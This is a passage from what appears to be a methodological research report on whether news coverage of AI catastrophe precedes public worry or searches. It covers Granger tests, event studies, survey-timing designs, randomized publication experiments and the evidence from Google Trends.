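Differencing can obscure gradual growth, which is a problem for studying AI coverage. If coverage grows by one story a week for two years, every weekly change is tiny, even though there are about 100 more stories a week by the end. Wells and colleagues point out that some media effects may accumulate over time or appear only after coverage passes a threshold. A test on weekly changes could miss such an effect completely. Some models can handle series that share a long-run path, but they also need long series.

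The researcher must also choose how many lags to include. Wells and colleagues say that the real delay of media effects is often unknown, and that many communication researchers simply use one lag. A better approach is to choose the number with an information criterion, a score that improves when the model fits better and worsens with each extra parameter. De Kock and Hovy computed three such scores for each model and generally used the number of lags that did best on at least two of them.

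After fitting the model, the researcher should check the errors for leftover autocorrelation, meaning that one week's error helps to predict the next week's. Leftover autocorrelation would show that the model has missed some of the series' dependence on its own past values, and past coverage might then appear useful only because it stands in for what the model missed. In one of de Kock and Hovy's positive results, coverage of the US politician Pete Buttigieg preceded changes in the sentiment of posts on r/News, a news forum on Reddit. The errors for both series failed this check, so de Kock and Hovy concluded that they could not reliably interpret the order.

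Finally, running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. A researcher who tries five search terms at four lags runs 20 tests. If the tests are independent and coverage has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one is positive at the usual 5% level. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for 20 tests. The invented result above, with a p-value of about 0.14%, would still be significant. It would not be if the researcher had also run all 20 tests in the other direction, because the threshold would fall to 0.125%.

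Many of the positive results that Kwak and colleagues counted could be due to chance. They tested every lag from 1 to 14 days and counted a pair as positive if any lag passed at the 5% level. If the 14 tests were independent, 51% of unrelated pairs would pass at least once. Tests at neighbouring lags overlap a lot, so the true figure is lower, but it is probably well above 5%. In the study, 25% of pairs passed in the news-first direction and 34% in the search-first direction. De Kock and Hovy were stricter. For each forum and outcome, they tested coverage of 50 political figures in both directions, making 100 tests, and used a correction that limits the expected share of positive results that are false.

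### Twenty-nine issues in the news and on social media

The best-known use of these methods in agenda-setting research is *The Dynamics of Public Attention* (2014), by W. Russell Neuman and three co-authors. They followed 29 political issues in the United States through 2012. As Wells and colleagues describe, the team built a list of keywords for each issue from the words people used in open-ended answers to a national election survey. They then counted mentions of each issue in traditional news media, Twitter posts, blogs and discussion boards, and ran VARs and Granger tests on the counts. They also reported formal tests for stationarity and tried different lags.

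Neuman and co-authors found a complex interaction between traditional and social media, in which influence appeared to run in both directions rather than only from traditional media to a mass audience. That result counts against the simplest version of agenda-setting, in which editors choose the issues and the public follows. It also differs from Behr and Iyengar's finding that public concern in the 1970s had little effect on television news, though they measured concern with polls rather than social media.

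There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Social media posts measure what people talk about, and people who post about politics are not typical of the public. Journalists and campaign staff post too, so some of the apparent influence of social media on the news may be journalists influencing one another. Testing 29 issues in both directions against three kinds of social media would also take 174 tests, and about nine would be positive at the 5% level even if neither the news nor social media affected the other.

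Later studies have often found influence in both directions too. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) compared the daily Twitter activity of British members of parliament and journalists on four topics. Journalists clearly led on COVID. On Ukraine, the cost of living and Brexit, each group's activity helped to predict the other's, so the test could not show who was leading. *Road to the White House* (2020) tested lags of up to 24 hours during US presidential primaries. News and Twitter again predicted each other, but the evidence was stronger for news influencing Twitter. Wells and colleagues, however, found that retweets of Donald Trump during the 2016 primaries tended to precede news coverage more than they followed it.

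None of these studies was about AI. The direction of influence evidently depends on the issue and on who counts as the public, so it would be hard to predict the direction for AI from the result for Brexit.

### An event that affects coverage first and searches later

A Granger test can pass every check above and still lead to a wrong conclusion about causes. The most serious problem is a common cause that affects the two series at different speeds.

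Suppose that AI companies release ten major products over 100 weeks, at irregular intervals. Newspapers print 40 extra stories in the week of each release. People take a few days to try the product, and searches rise by 20 points the week after. Suppose also that coverage has no effect on searches.

Past searches don't help predict the jumps, because the releases are irregular. The jumps therefore add about 3,600 to the RSS of the smaller model. If ordinary weekly variation adds another 1,000, the total is 4,600. Last week's coverage predicts every jump perfectly, so adding it reduces the RSS to 1,000. F is then 3,600 / (1,000/97), or about 349, which is far higher than in the first example. The estimate of *c* is 0.5, as if every extra story led to half a point of search interest, even though the true effect is zero.

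More data would only make the false result more convincing. Adding the releases to both equations would help if coverage sometimes varied for other reasons, because the researcher could then see whether searches also rose after weeks with many stories but no release. The definition of Granger causality quoted by Healthcare Economist already requires the past of a series to contain helpful information that is not found in "a group of other appropriate variables". Two-variable tests are common but don't meet this requirement, because they include no other variables.

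But a researcher can add only recorded events, and has to decide how large each one was. If GPT-4 and a minor update each counted as one release, much of GPT-4's effect would wrongly show up as an effect of coverage. Some things that might make people uneasy about AI, such as a colleague's demonstration, don't appear in any list of events.

De Kock and Hovy's results illustrate the problem. Coverage of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in May 2020, Granger-caused more anger and more posts per user on r/News. It also Granger-caused an increase in the number of people posting, which Granger-caused more coverage. They suggest a feedback loop between the news and the forum, but the weeks of protests after the murder could also explain these results, since they gave people something to post about and reporters something to cover every day. Their models controlled for the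 total amount of news and the day of the week, neither of which measures the size of the protests.

de Kock and Hovy acknowledge the problem. They also found that changes in the use of words such as "protests" and "cdc" on r/News preceded changes on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and said they could not exclude that both forums were reacting to the same events, with Stormfront slightly slower.

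### A one-day lead that disappears in weekly data

Measuring too seldom can hide a real effect. Suppose newspapers print a burst of stories about AI on a Tuesday, the stories lead people to search for AI on Wednesday, and coverage and searches are back to normal by Thursday. Daily data would show coverage rising first, but weekly data would show both rising in the same week. Because the previous week's coverage was ordinary, it wouldn't help predict the rise in searches.

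Suppose there are 14 such bursts in 100 weeks, spread evenly over the days of the week and never in adjacent weeks. Twelve happen between Monday and Saturday, and searches rise in the same calendar week. The other two happen on a Sunday, and searches rise the next week. Searches therefore rise after 2 of the 14 weeks with a burst, or 14%, and after 12 of the 86 weeks without one, which is also 14%. Last week's coverage doesn't help predict this week's searches, even though coverage caused every rise.

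In *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018) studied more than 100,000 articles from the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* between 2003 and 2016. They suspected that the paper wrote more about the United States to distract readers from economic trouble at home. In monthly data, a fall in the Russian stock market Granger-caused more mentions of the United States, with a 10% drop coming before a rise of about 3.5% in how often the country was mentioned. They found no significant result in quarterly or yearly data. But a strong correlation can occur without a significant Granger result, and the yearly correlation between coverage of the United States and Russian GDP was −0.83, stronger than the monthly correlation of −0.54 between that coverage and the stock market.

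Daily data don't always solve the problem. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of rain in a small river basin, which can affect the flow of water within hours, so the effect looks instantaneous in daily records. News spreads at least as fast. Wells and colleagues tried to use finer intervals for news, but publication times differed so much between archives that they could not use intervals shorter than a day for most outlets.

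Another difficulty is that Google Trends supplies daily figures only for short periods and weekly figures for longer ones. To get daily figures over a longer period, Kwak and colleagues requested two seven-month periods that overlapped by one day, then rescaled both so that searches for the United States matched on that day. Covering three years of daily searches about AI this way would require joining at least six such periods. Google rounds its scores to whole numbers, so a score of 4 on the shared day could stand for anything from 3.5 to 4.5. That could make the scale of everything after the join wrong by about 12%.

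### News that reports an event in advance

The order of events can also mislead when reporters know what is coming. Newspapers write about a solar eclipse the day before it happens, and searches for "eclipse" peak during it. The articles predict the searches very well, but most of the people searching would have looked up the eclipse anyway.

AI companies often announce products in advance, and governments schedule summits months ahead. Suppose that newspapers normally print 2 stories a day about an AI company but print 12 on the day before each of its launches. Search interest rises from its usual 20 to 60 on launch day because people want to find and use the product. A daily Granger test would give a strongly positive result, with each extra story predicting 4 more points of search interest the next day. A campaigner who trusted this estimate might persuade editors to run 10 more stories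 on an ordinary day, expecting search interest to rise by 40 points. If the stories had no effect of their own, it would stay at 20.

Anticipation can also produce the opposite mistake. If people hear a rumour about a new model and search for its release date, but newspapers wait for the official announcement, searches will come before coverage. A researcher might call this reverse agenda-setting, even though editors would have covered the launch regardless of the searches.

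Adding launches to the model is harder here than in the case of a common cause, because the launch comes after the coverage, so a model that includes only past launches would leave it out. The researcher needs to know when each launch became public knowledge, and there may be no such date for launches that were rumoured.

### Why a few polls a year are not enough

So far the outcome measured has been searches or posts. Polls on how worried people are, or how important they consider the issue, come closer to what most people mean by public concern, but pollsters seldom ask about AI often enough for a Granger test.

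In the first example, past coverage reduced the RSS by 10%. With one lag, 13 quarterly polls covering three years would give 12 observations to predict. The same 10% reduction would then produce an F of 1.0, below the cutoff of about 5.1 for so few observations. Coverage would have to reduce the RSS by about 36% to reach the cutoff. A negative result would therefore mean very little, since the test could miss a fairly large effect. With two lags, the larger model would have five parameters and only 11 observations.

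The polls are also noisy. Two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by four points by chance, so a real rise of two or three points after a wave of coverage would be hard to detect. The effect might also fade before the next poll. In the impulse response above, searches were 3 points above normal after one week but would be less than a tenth of a point above normal after 13 weeks. If worry faded that quickly, a quarterly poll would almost always miss it.

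Researchers sometimes run Granger tests on yearly data. In *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018) tested whether the volume of news on more than 20 subjects preceded yearly search interest in them. They reported that it did, with a median F of 5.72 against a cutoff of 4.39. But Google's search data begin in 2004, so each series could have had only about 15 yearly values. Their description of the news also suggests that coverage and searches had a common cause. They found that articles about surveillance rose by 220% in 2013, and that 93% of that year's articles were mainly about Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American spying that summer. A yearly series cannot show whether people searched because of the leak, the articles, or the arguments in Congress that followed.

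Surveys can support a Granger test if they run continuously. Wells and colleagues list a study by Searles and Smith that tested television news against the National Annenberg Election Survey, which interviewed new people every day during presidential campaigns. A similar survey of worry about AI would require 104,000 interviews over two years, at 1,000 people a week.

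## How can the effect of coverage be separated from the effect of the event it reports?

AI seldom gets a week of heavy news coverage unless a company has launched something or a well-known person has issued a warning. Researchers can measure how concern changes around a dated event, but this combines the effects of the event and its coverage. To isolate the effect of coverage, they need coverage that varied for reasons unrelated to AI, such as random assignment or the Olympics displacing AI stories.

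### Measuring the change around an event

In an event study, the researcher chooses a baseline period before a dated event, uses it to project how a measure would have moved without the event, and subtracts that projection from the measure's actual values just after the event.

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people every week, and the share worried about AI is 38%, 39%, 40% and 41% in the four weeks before a prominent warning. The week after the warning, it is 46%, which is 6.5 points above the average of 39.5% for the previous four weeks. But worry was already rising by a point a week and would have reached 42% if that trend had continued, so the share is only 4 points higher than expected.

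Placebo dates show whether a 4-point rise is unusual. The researcher pretends that the warning came in an ordinary week and repeats the calculation, perhaps for 40 different weeks. With 1,000 interviews a week, sampling error alone would produce a departure of at least 4 points, up or down, in about four of the 40. The rise after the real warning would therefore be weak evidence that the warning had any effect.

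Even a much clearer departure would not show how much of it the coverage caused. If the event were a product launch, the event study would produce the same estimate whether 3 of the 4 points came from people using the product and 1 from the news, or the reverse.

Comparing heavily covered events with lightly covered ones doesn't separate the two effects, because whatever leads editors to cover an event more may also alarm the public. In *Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) ran event studies on 135 million articles from 466 news sources to measure how much attention disasters received in other countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got far more than floods or droughts, and coverage was strongly related to the number of deaths. If the most heavily covered disasters also alarmed people the most, the deaths could explain both the coverage and the alarm. GPT-4 likewise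 got more coverage than a minor update partly because it was a bigger change.

### Events that interrupt a survey

Few pollsters ask about AI every week, but many surveys take weeks or months to complete, and sometimes an event happens partway through. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, explain how researchers can then compare people who answered before the event with people who answered after it. Both groups get the same questions, and their answers may be only days apart.

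For the difference to be an effect of the event, the interview date must affect people's answers only through the event. The two groups must also be alike enough that they would have given similar answers if the event had not happened.

People interviewed before an event often differ from those interviewed after it, because interviewers reach some people sooner than others. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed significantly later in 18 of 21 countries. Those who answered early tended to be older, less educated and out of work or retired. If older people worried more about AI, worry would seem to fall during the survey even without an event. Interviewers may also finish one region before starting the next. The UCLA thesis *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* points out that the people interviewed before and after the event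 would then live in different places.

Muñoz and colleagues examined the terrorist attack on the staff of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, which happened while the survey was under way in France. Satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher after the attack. But the later respondents were younger, more educated and less likely to support the governing party. They therefore kept only the interviews within 20 days of the attack, which cut the sample from 1,867 people to about 300. They then reweighted the answers to make the groups more alike and allowed for differences between regions. The estimate rose to 1.07 points.

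That figure reflects both the attack and the reactions to it, including news coverage. Politicians from all parties and foreign leaders joined huge marches, and the attack dominated French news until 25 January. Muñoz and colleagues call such reactions "collateral events" and say that researchers should interpret the estimate as the joint effect of an event and the reactions to it.

The same 20-day window would work badly for the pause letter of 29 March 2023. The window would begin on 9 March, so some of the "before" group would have answered before GPT-4's release on 14 March and others after it. Campaigners also choose when to publish. If they wait until interest in AI is growing, worry may be higher after their warning simply because it was already rising.

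A researcher can look for such a trend by splitting the "before" group at its midpoint, a placebo date, and checking whether worry seems to jump there too. Only 6 of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed used placebo dates. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, ran more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods gave false positives at more than twice the intended 5% rate. A single result that barely reaches significance at the 5% level is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

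### How large a change two polls can detect

Most polls about AI are much further apart than the two halves of one survey, and a pair of them can miss quite large changes. Suppose two pollsters each interview 1,000 people, one before a wave of warnings and one after, and about 40% of people are worried. The standard error of the difference between the polls is:

*√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points*

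A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points. But if the true change were exactly 4.3 points, sampling error would push the measured change below that threshold half the time. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change. That requires a true change of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 6 points.

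A warning could have a large effect on the people who hear about it and still raise worry in the whole country by much less than 6 points. If 30% of the public hears about it and worry in that group rises by 10 points, worry in the whole country rises by 3. Two polls of 1,000 people each would detect a 3-point rise only about 28% of the time, and when they did, they would overstate it as at least 4.3 points. To detect it with 80% power, each poll would need about 4,200 respondents.

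Splitting a single survey makes small changes even harder to detect. If an event comes late in a survey of 1,000 people, with 800 interviewed before it and 200 after, the survey can reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. Similar results in two polls from before and after the spring of 2023 would therefore be poor evidence that the warnings had no effect.

### A nuclear war film with an announced date

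A baseline is also hard to choose when everyone knows that an event is coming, as with *The Day After*, the 1983 film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes weeks of news coverage and controversy before ABC showed the film on 20 November. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained advance copies and organized viewing parties, while supporters of nuclear deterrence warned that the film would overwhelm the public.

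Two teams surveyed people before and after the broadcast, but they chose different baselines. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) did both rounds of a national telephone survey on the evening of the broadcast. They found that the film did not transform views on nuclear war or armaments, though it unexpectedly helped President Reagan. The result suggests that watching the film changed few opinions straight away. But people had already had weeks to read about it, and the survey can't show whether that publicity had changed any opinions.

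In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) studied the same people two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. The salience of nuclear war and people's estimates of its probability changed substantially. People gave themselves a lower chance of surviving a war and felt less able to help prevent one, yet more of them intended to do something about nuclear war. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed.

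If they are right, the coverage of the film affected people who never saw it, which is close to what agenda-setting predicts. But there are other explanations. The Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, so anyone interviewed later had another reason to think about nuclear war. People who didn't watch could have talked to people who did. The first interview may also have prompted people to think about the subject.

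The two surveys also asked about different things. Americans already favored a freeze, which left little room for their policy views to shift. Fiske's 1986 review of more than 50 studies, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, put support for a mutual freeze at 77% and found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war. A film could easily make such people think about the danger more often without changing their policy preferences.

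In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) count *The Day After* as a success in raising salience but doubt that warnings of AI catastrophe can work the same way. They argue that in 1983 everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, while AI catastrophe has no such precedent. This is plausible, but Zucker's argument suggests the opposite, because people with no experience of a danger depend more on the media to learn about it.

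### Publishing stories in randomly chosen weeks

Researchers could separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events if they could decide when newspapers ran their stories. King, Schneer and White (2017) spent years persuading news outlets to let them do this for *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, publication raised discussion by 19.4% on the first day.

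For each experiment, King and colleagues chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and a group of two to five outlets. The outlets agreed on a subject within that area, and each prepared an article that wasn't tied to breaking news. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news on the subject, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

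The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.72 in the others, so the experiment added about three. Twitter users wrote about 13,166 extra posts on the policy area over the six days from publication, 10.4% more than usual for that period. King and colleagues report a 62.7% increase because they compare the extra posts from the whole period with the usual number for a single day. The increase had faded to roughly nothing by the sixth day.

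Among posts that expressed an opinion, the share that agreed with the articles also rose by about 2.3 percentage points, though the rise was statistically significant only when the researchers combined five or six days. They caution that the articles may not have changed anyone's mind and may just have led more people who already agreed to speak up.

Because a coin flip decided which week the articles ran, neither events nor public interest can easily explain why people posted more that week. This makes the experiment much better evidence that coverage affects public discussion than any correlation between the two. The size of the effect is less certain. King and colleagues kept adding experiments until their main result was statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate an effect, and they say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate. Only about 570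 of the extra posts concerned the articles' specific subjects. The rest were about the wider policy area, so most of the effect depends on articles about, say, an immigration protest leading people to post about immigration in general.

The experiment did not include AI among its 11 areas, and it measured posts rather than worry or issue importance. Researchers could repeat it with articles about AI catastrophe, since outlets can usually wait a week to publish an article on why some scientists fear extinction. But they would have to measure searches or posts, because three extra articles in mostly small outlets would be unlikely to change national worry by the 6 points needed for two ordinary polls to detect a change.

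The results also apply to quiet weeks. When a major launch has already filled the newspapers, three more articles might add nothing, or they might reach people who are unusually eager to read about AI.

### When other news crowds out a story

Researchers who don't have editors' cooperation can look for weeks in which other news happened to push a story out. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses this approach to test whether television coverage of foreign disasters led the American government to send aid. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot six classmates near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims got no American relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered that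 one, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

Eisensee and Strömberg compared 5,212 disasters from 1968 to 2002. They measured competing news by whether the Olympics were on and how many minutes the evening news spent on its top three segments. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

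If competing news affects relief only by displacing coverage, the effect of coverage is the fall in relief divided by the fall in coverage. For the top three segments, this implies that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 74 percentage points. Using the Olympics alone gives 110 points, but a probability can't rise by more than 100, so the method can be very imprecise. Eisensee and Strömberg used both measures, controlled for the severity of the disaster, and estimated 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

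The estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The largest disasters get both coverage and aid whatever else is in the news. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think that coverage raised the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. An estimate for AI would have the same limit. It might apply to a think tank's report on extinction risk, which editors could easily drop, but not to the launch of GPT-4.

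In an invented example for AI, newspapers print 60 stories about AI risk in an ordinary week but only 40 in a week of the Olympics. Search interest in AI risk averages 30 in ordinary weeks and 26 during the Olympics. The estimated effect of coverage is:

*(30 − 26) / (60 − 40) = 0.2 points of search interest per story*

This is correct only if the Olympics reduce searches about AI risk solely by displacing news stories about it. But people watching the Olympics also have less time to search for other things. And because Google Trends scores measure a topic's share of all searches, a score of 30 would fall to about 27 if the Olympics led people to make 10% more searches in total, even if the number of searches about AI risk stayed the same.

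The researcher can test for this with searches on a subject that newspapers cover equally little in both kinds of week, such as recipes. If the score for recipes also falls by a tenth during the Olympics, the expected score for AI risk is 27 rather than 30. The missing stories can then account for only 1 point, and the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.05 points per story. Even 0.05 could be too high if sport distracts people from current affairs more than from cooking.

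Eisensee and Strömberg faced a similar objection, that a huge story might distract officials from foreign disasters. For each year, they removed the third of disasters that coincided with the most competing news. They then compared only quiet and moderately busy periods, when officials were unlikely to be distracted. The estimated effect of coverage barely changed, although it became much less precise. A study of AI could likewise leave out the Olympics and compare quiet weeks with ordinary ones.

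This method is harder to apply to AI than to natural disasters because people can choose when some AI events happen. A company can postpone a launch, and a campaigner can hold back an open letter, until the Olympics are over. Coverage and searches would then both be lower during the Games because less was happening in AI. The method would work better for events whose date nobody chooses, such as an accident involving an AI system.

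## Does AI coverage come before searches about AI?

Nobody appears to have published a Granger test of whether news coverage of AI catastrophe predicts web searches. The nearest evidence is a set of charts comparing news with searches, an analysis of searches around the spring of 2023, and a statistical model that uses patents instead of news. Most of this evidence concerns AI in general, and none of it isolates the effect of coverage as an experiment would.

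### Television coverage of a rumor about Obama

Brian Weeks and Brian Southwell tested whether news coverage leads people to search for a subject, using the false rumor during the 2008 US presidential campaign that Barack Obama was secretly Muslim. They compared Google searches for the rumor with stories about it on seven television networks and in more than 25 newspapers from 1 June to election day, 4 November, according to Ohio State University's *Television Drove Viewers To The Web To Explore Obama-Muslim Rumors* (2010).

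Searches rose on days with more television coverage. They fell the next day, and by the fourth day had no association with the original coverage. Newspaper coverage did not strongly predict searches. Weeks suggested that most newspaper articles refuted the rumor so clearly that readers had nothing left to look up. Cable shows, which made up 89% of the television reports, often had pundits argue both sides, so viewers may have searched to find out who was right. If so, a televised argument about whether AI will kill everyone should prompt more searches than an article that reaches a firm conclusion.

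The study is weaker evidence about which came first. Viewers may have searched for what they had just seen, but a campaign event could also have sent reporters and the public to the same subject on the same day. Weeks and Southwell tested for reverse agenda-setting by checking whether searches on one day were related to coverage a week later, and found no relationship. But the association between coverage and later searches disappeared within four days, and if searches affected coverage for an equally short time, a one-week gap would miss the effect. A producer who noticed on Monday that people were asking about the rumor would probably put it on air on Tuesday.

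Researchers have since used searches to measure attention to other subjects. *Media coverage and public attention to fake news* (2026) did this for the idea of "fake news" from 2016 to 2022. *Assessing disinformation through the dynamics of supply and demand* (2021) ran a Granger test on Italian news and searches about coronavirus, so the same test is possible for AI.

### What a search can reveal about worry

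People may search because they are curious or have homework, not only because they are afraid, and some people worry without searching. A rise in searches is therefore reasonable evidence that a subject has become more salient, but poor evidence of what people believe about it.

Some analysts have drawn stronger conclusions. *AI anxiety surges among Americans in 2025* reports that Cybernews and nexos.ai treated queries such as "is ai legal" and "is ai private" as signs of worry. But someone who asks whether AI is private may fear surveillance or just want to know whether it's safe to paste a contract into a chatbot. As more people use chatbots, more will ask practical questions like this, even if nobody becomes more anxious.

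The choice of terms also matters, for both searches and news. Search data for the exact phrase "AI extinction" leave out people who search for "will AI kill us all". Google offers broader "topics" that combine alternative spellings, related words and names in other languages, according to OECD.AI's *Google Trends Data*. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News* found that television mentions of those two names surged in January and February 2023 and then fell, apart from a rise in May. But business channels mentioned "generative AI" and "large language models" more often from April, so a researcher who counted only "ChatGPT" would have exaggerated the decline in AI coverage.

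More recent search data may understate interest in AI, because people now ask chatbots some of their questions. MediaPost's *ChatGPT News Wave* (2025) reports estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic company, that news-related ChatGPT prompts grew by 212% between January 2024 and May 2025 while the equivalent Google searches fell by 5%. People interested in AI are probably among the most likely to have switched.

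Some changes in search volume have no obvious explanation. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August, and returned to their earlier trend the next day. Public interest seldom ends so abruptly, so automated searches or a change in Google's data seem more likely causes than sustained public concern. A researcher who didn't notice this might attribute the jump to news coverage from the day before.

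### ChatGPT and generative AI

The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, has compared AI coverage with searches twice. Its *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* shows that online coverage of ChatGPT began on its launch day, 30 November 2022, and rose sharply from 4 December. It then held steady until 4 January, when it started to climb again. Searches followed a nearly identical path but lacked the peak that coverage reached on 7 December.

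The launch could have driven both coverage and searches, so the similarity between the two lines doesn't show that either affected the other. The peak in coverage on 7 December is more informative. If each story sent some readers to Google, searches should have peaked that day or soon after. They didn't, which is evidence against a strong effect of coverage, but only from one day.

Many people search for "ChatGPT" just to open it, so these searches partly measure use. Suppose 80 of every 100 searches come from people trying to reach the website and 20 from people curious about what they have read. If coverage doubled the searches made out of curiosity, the total would rise by only 20%.

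Television was the medium that mattered most in the Obama study, but the Columbia Journalism Review found that stations did not begin to air nearly daily stories about chatbots until early 2023. Searches for ChatGPT had already risen sharply in December, so this daily coverage could not have started that increase, although it may have contributed to the second one, in January.

GDELT's other comparison, *Generative AI Coverage Steady In Business Press But Fall In Search Interest*, reports that mentions of "generative AI" and "large language models" surged on business television in April 2023 and were fairly stable from July. General news channels covered the subject very little. US searches for both terms began to fall while business coverage was still stable.

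The simple equations in a VAR would not predict this. The earlier invented example used coefficients of 0.3 for last week's coverage and 0.4 for last week's searches. With those values, if coverage stays ten stories above normal, searches rise to 5 points above normal and stay there (0.3 × 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 5). If searches fall while coverage is steady, something else must be lowering them, or people must be responding less to each story.

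Continued coverage might keep a subject on people's minds without producing more searches, since someone who looks up "large language model" in April has no need to look it up again in August. *Media agenda setting and online search traffic*, a study of breaking news, found that searches about serious subjects drop off quickly, while searches about soft news fade more slowly. A fall in searches would therefore not show that the coverage had lost its effect.

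Reverse agenda-setting wouldn't predict this divergence either. If producers had been following public interest, they should have cut coverage as searches fell, though perhaps after a delay. Business channels had another reason to keep covering AI, since their viewers own shares in AI companies.

Neither comparison is very informative about catastrophe coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found that existential risks featured in only 6.7% of its sample of news about AI's risks and harms in North America, and 9.0% in Europe. If 7 of every 100 such stories are about existential risk, doubling those 7 raises the total only to 107, a change that would barely show on a chart of all AI news.

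### Searches about extinction and current harms in 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked at searches about existential risk separately. In 2023, critics complained that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms that AI was already causing. At the end of that year, Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to check whether interest in those harms had fallen. The data covered existential risk, four current concerns (algorithmic bias, AI ethics, autonomous weapons and copyright), and the names of prominent critics and their organizations.

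Interest in existential risk rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and later subsided. Grunewald attributed the rise largely to GPT-4 and the warnings that followed. Interest in most of the current concerns did not fall. Grunewald compared the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings with the months after the warnings. In the later period, searches were 1.0 standard deviation higher for "AI ethics", 1.3 higher for "copyright", and 0.5 lower for autonomous weapons.

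These changes could reflect growing interest in AI, so Grunewald estimated the relationship while holding general interest in AI fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright" and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Grunewald concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to current harms, but called the search data weak evidence because the model probably left out other factors that affect both kinds of search.

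This analysis can help judge whether AI issues compete for attention, but it can't show whether coverage came first, because it uses only search data. The results could have looked the same if heavy newspaper coverage had caused all the interest in both extinction and bias. The model also assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk and not the reverse. If the warnings led people to read more about AI, and some then searched for algorithmic bias, the model would not count those searches as an effect of the warnings.

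Trippenbach and colleagues tracked worldwide searches over a longer period, from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low at first and peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger one in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the stories about Raine's death appeared. Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that the prominent warnings increased public interest in regulating AI.

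The May 2023 peak is the best sign in any of these studies that catastrophe coverage can lead to searches. Like the pause letter, the statement reached the public mainly through the news and social media. GPT-4 had come out eleven weeks earlier, so its launch is unlikely to explain the peak. But the chart doesn't show the amount of coverage, so we can't tell whether more stories would have led to more searches. Some people may also have been searching for the statement itself, which contained the word "extinction".

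The flat line for "AI regulation" is less convincing. When Google Trends plots several terms together, it scales them all to the highest point among them, which scores 100, so rounding can hide changes in the less popular terms. Suppose "AI suicide" reached 100 in August 2025, and "AI regulation" had risen from 0.6 to 1.4 after the pause letter. The chart would show 1 both times, although searches had more than doubled. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compares AI searches with searches for Taylor Swift because a familiar subject helps readers judge how large a term is. But a large comparison term also hides small changes, so a separate chart of "AI regulation" would be a fairer test.

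Even that chart might miss people who wanted regulation, since someone worried about AI could sign a petition without searching for the word. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

### Patents and searches from 2014 to 2023

The most elaborate study of timing measures patents instead of news. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested whether the publication of US patents on AI helps predict Americans' searches about AI, or the reverse. They counted patent documents each month from 2014 to 2023 in eight areas, such as speech and hardware. They then combined searches for 20 terms into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in those searches. The index captured 59% of the variation.

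The search terms range from "machine learning" and "self-driving car" to "AI regulation" and "ChatGPT". None refers to extinction or loss of control, so the index measures attention to AI in general. It may also understate the most recent interest, because the main analysis left out a second component that reflected the later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance.

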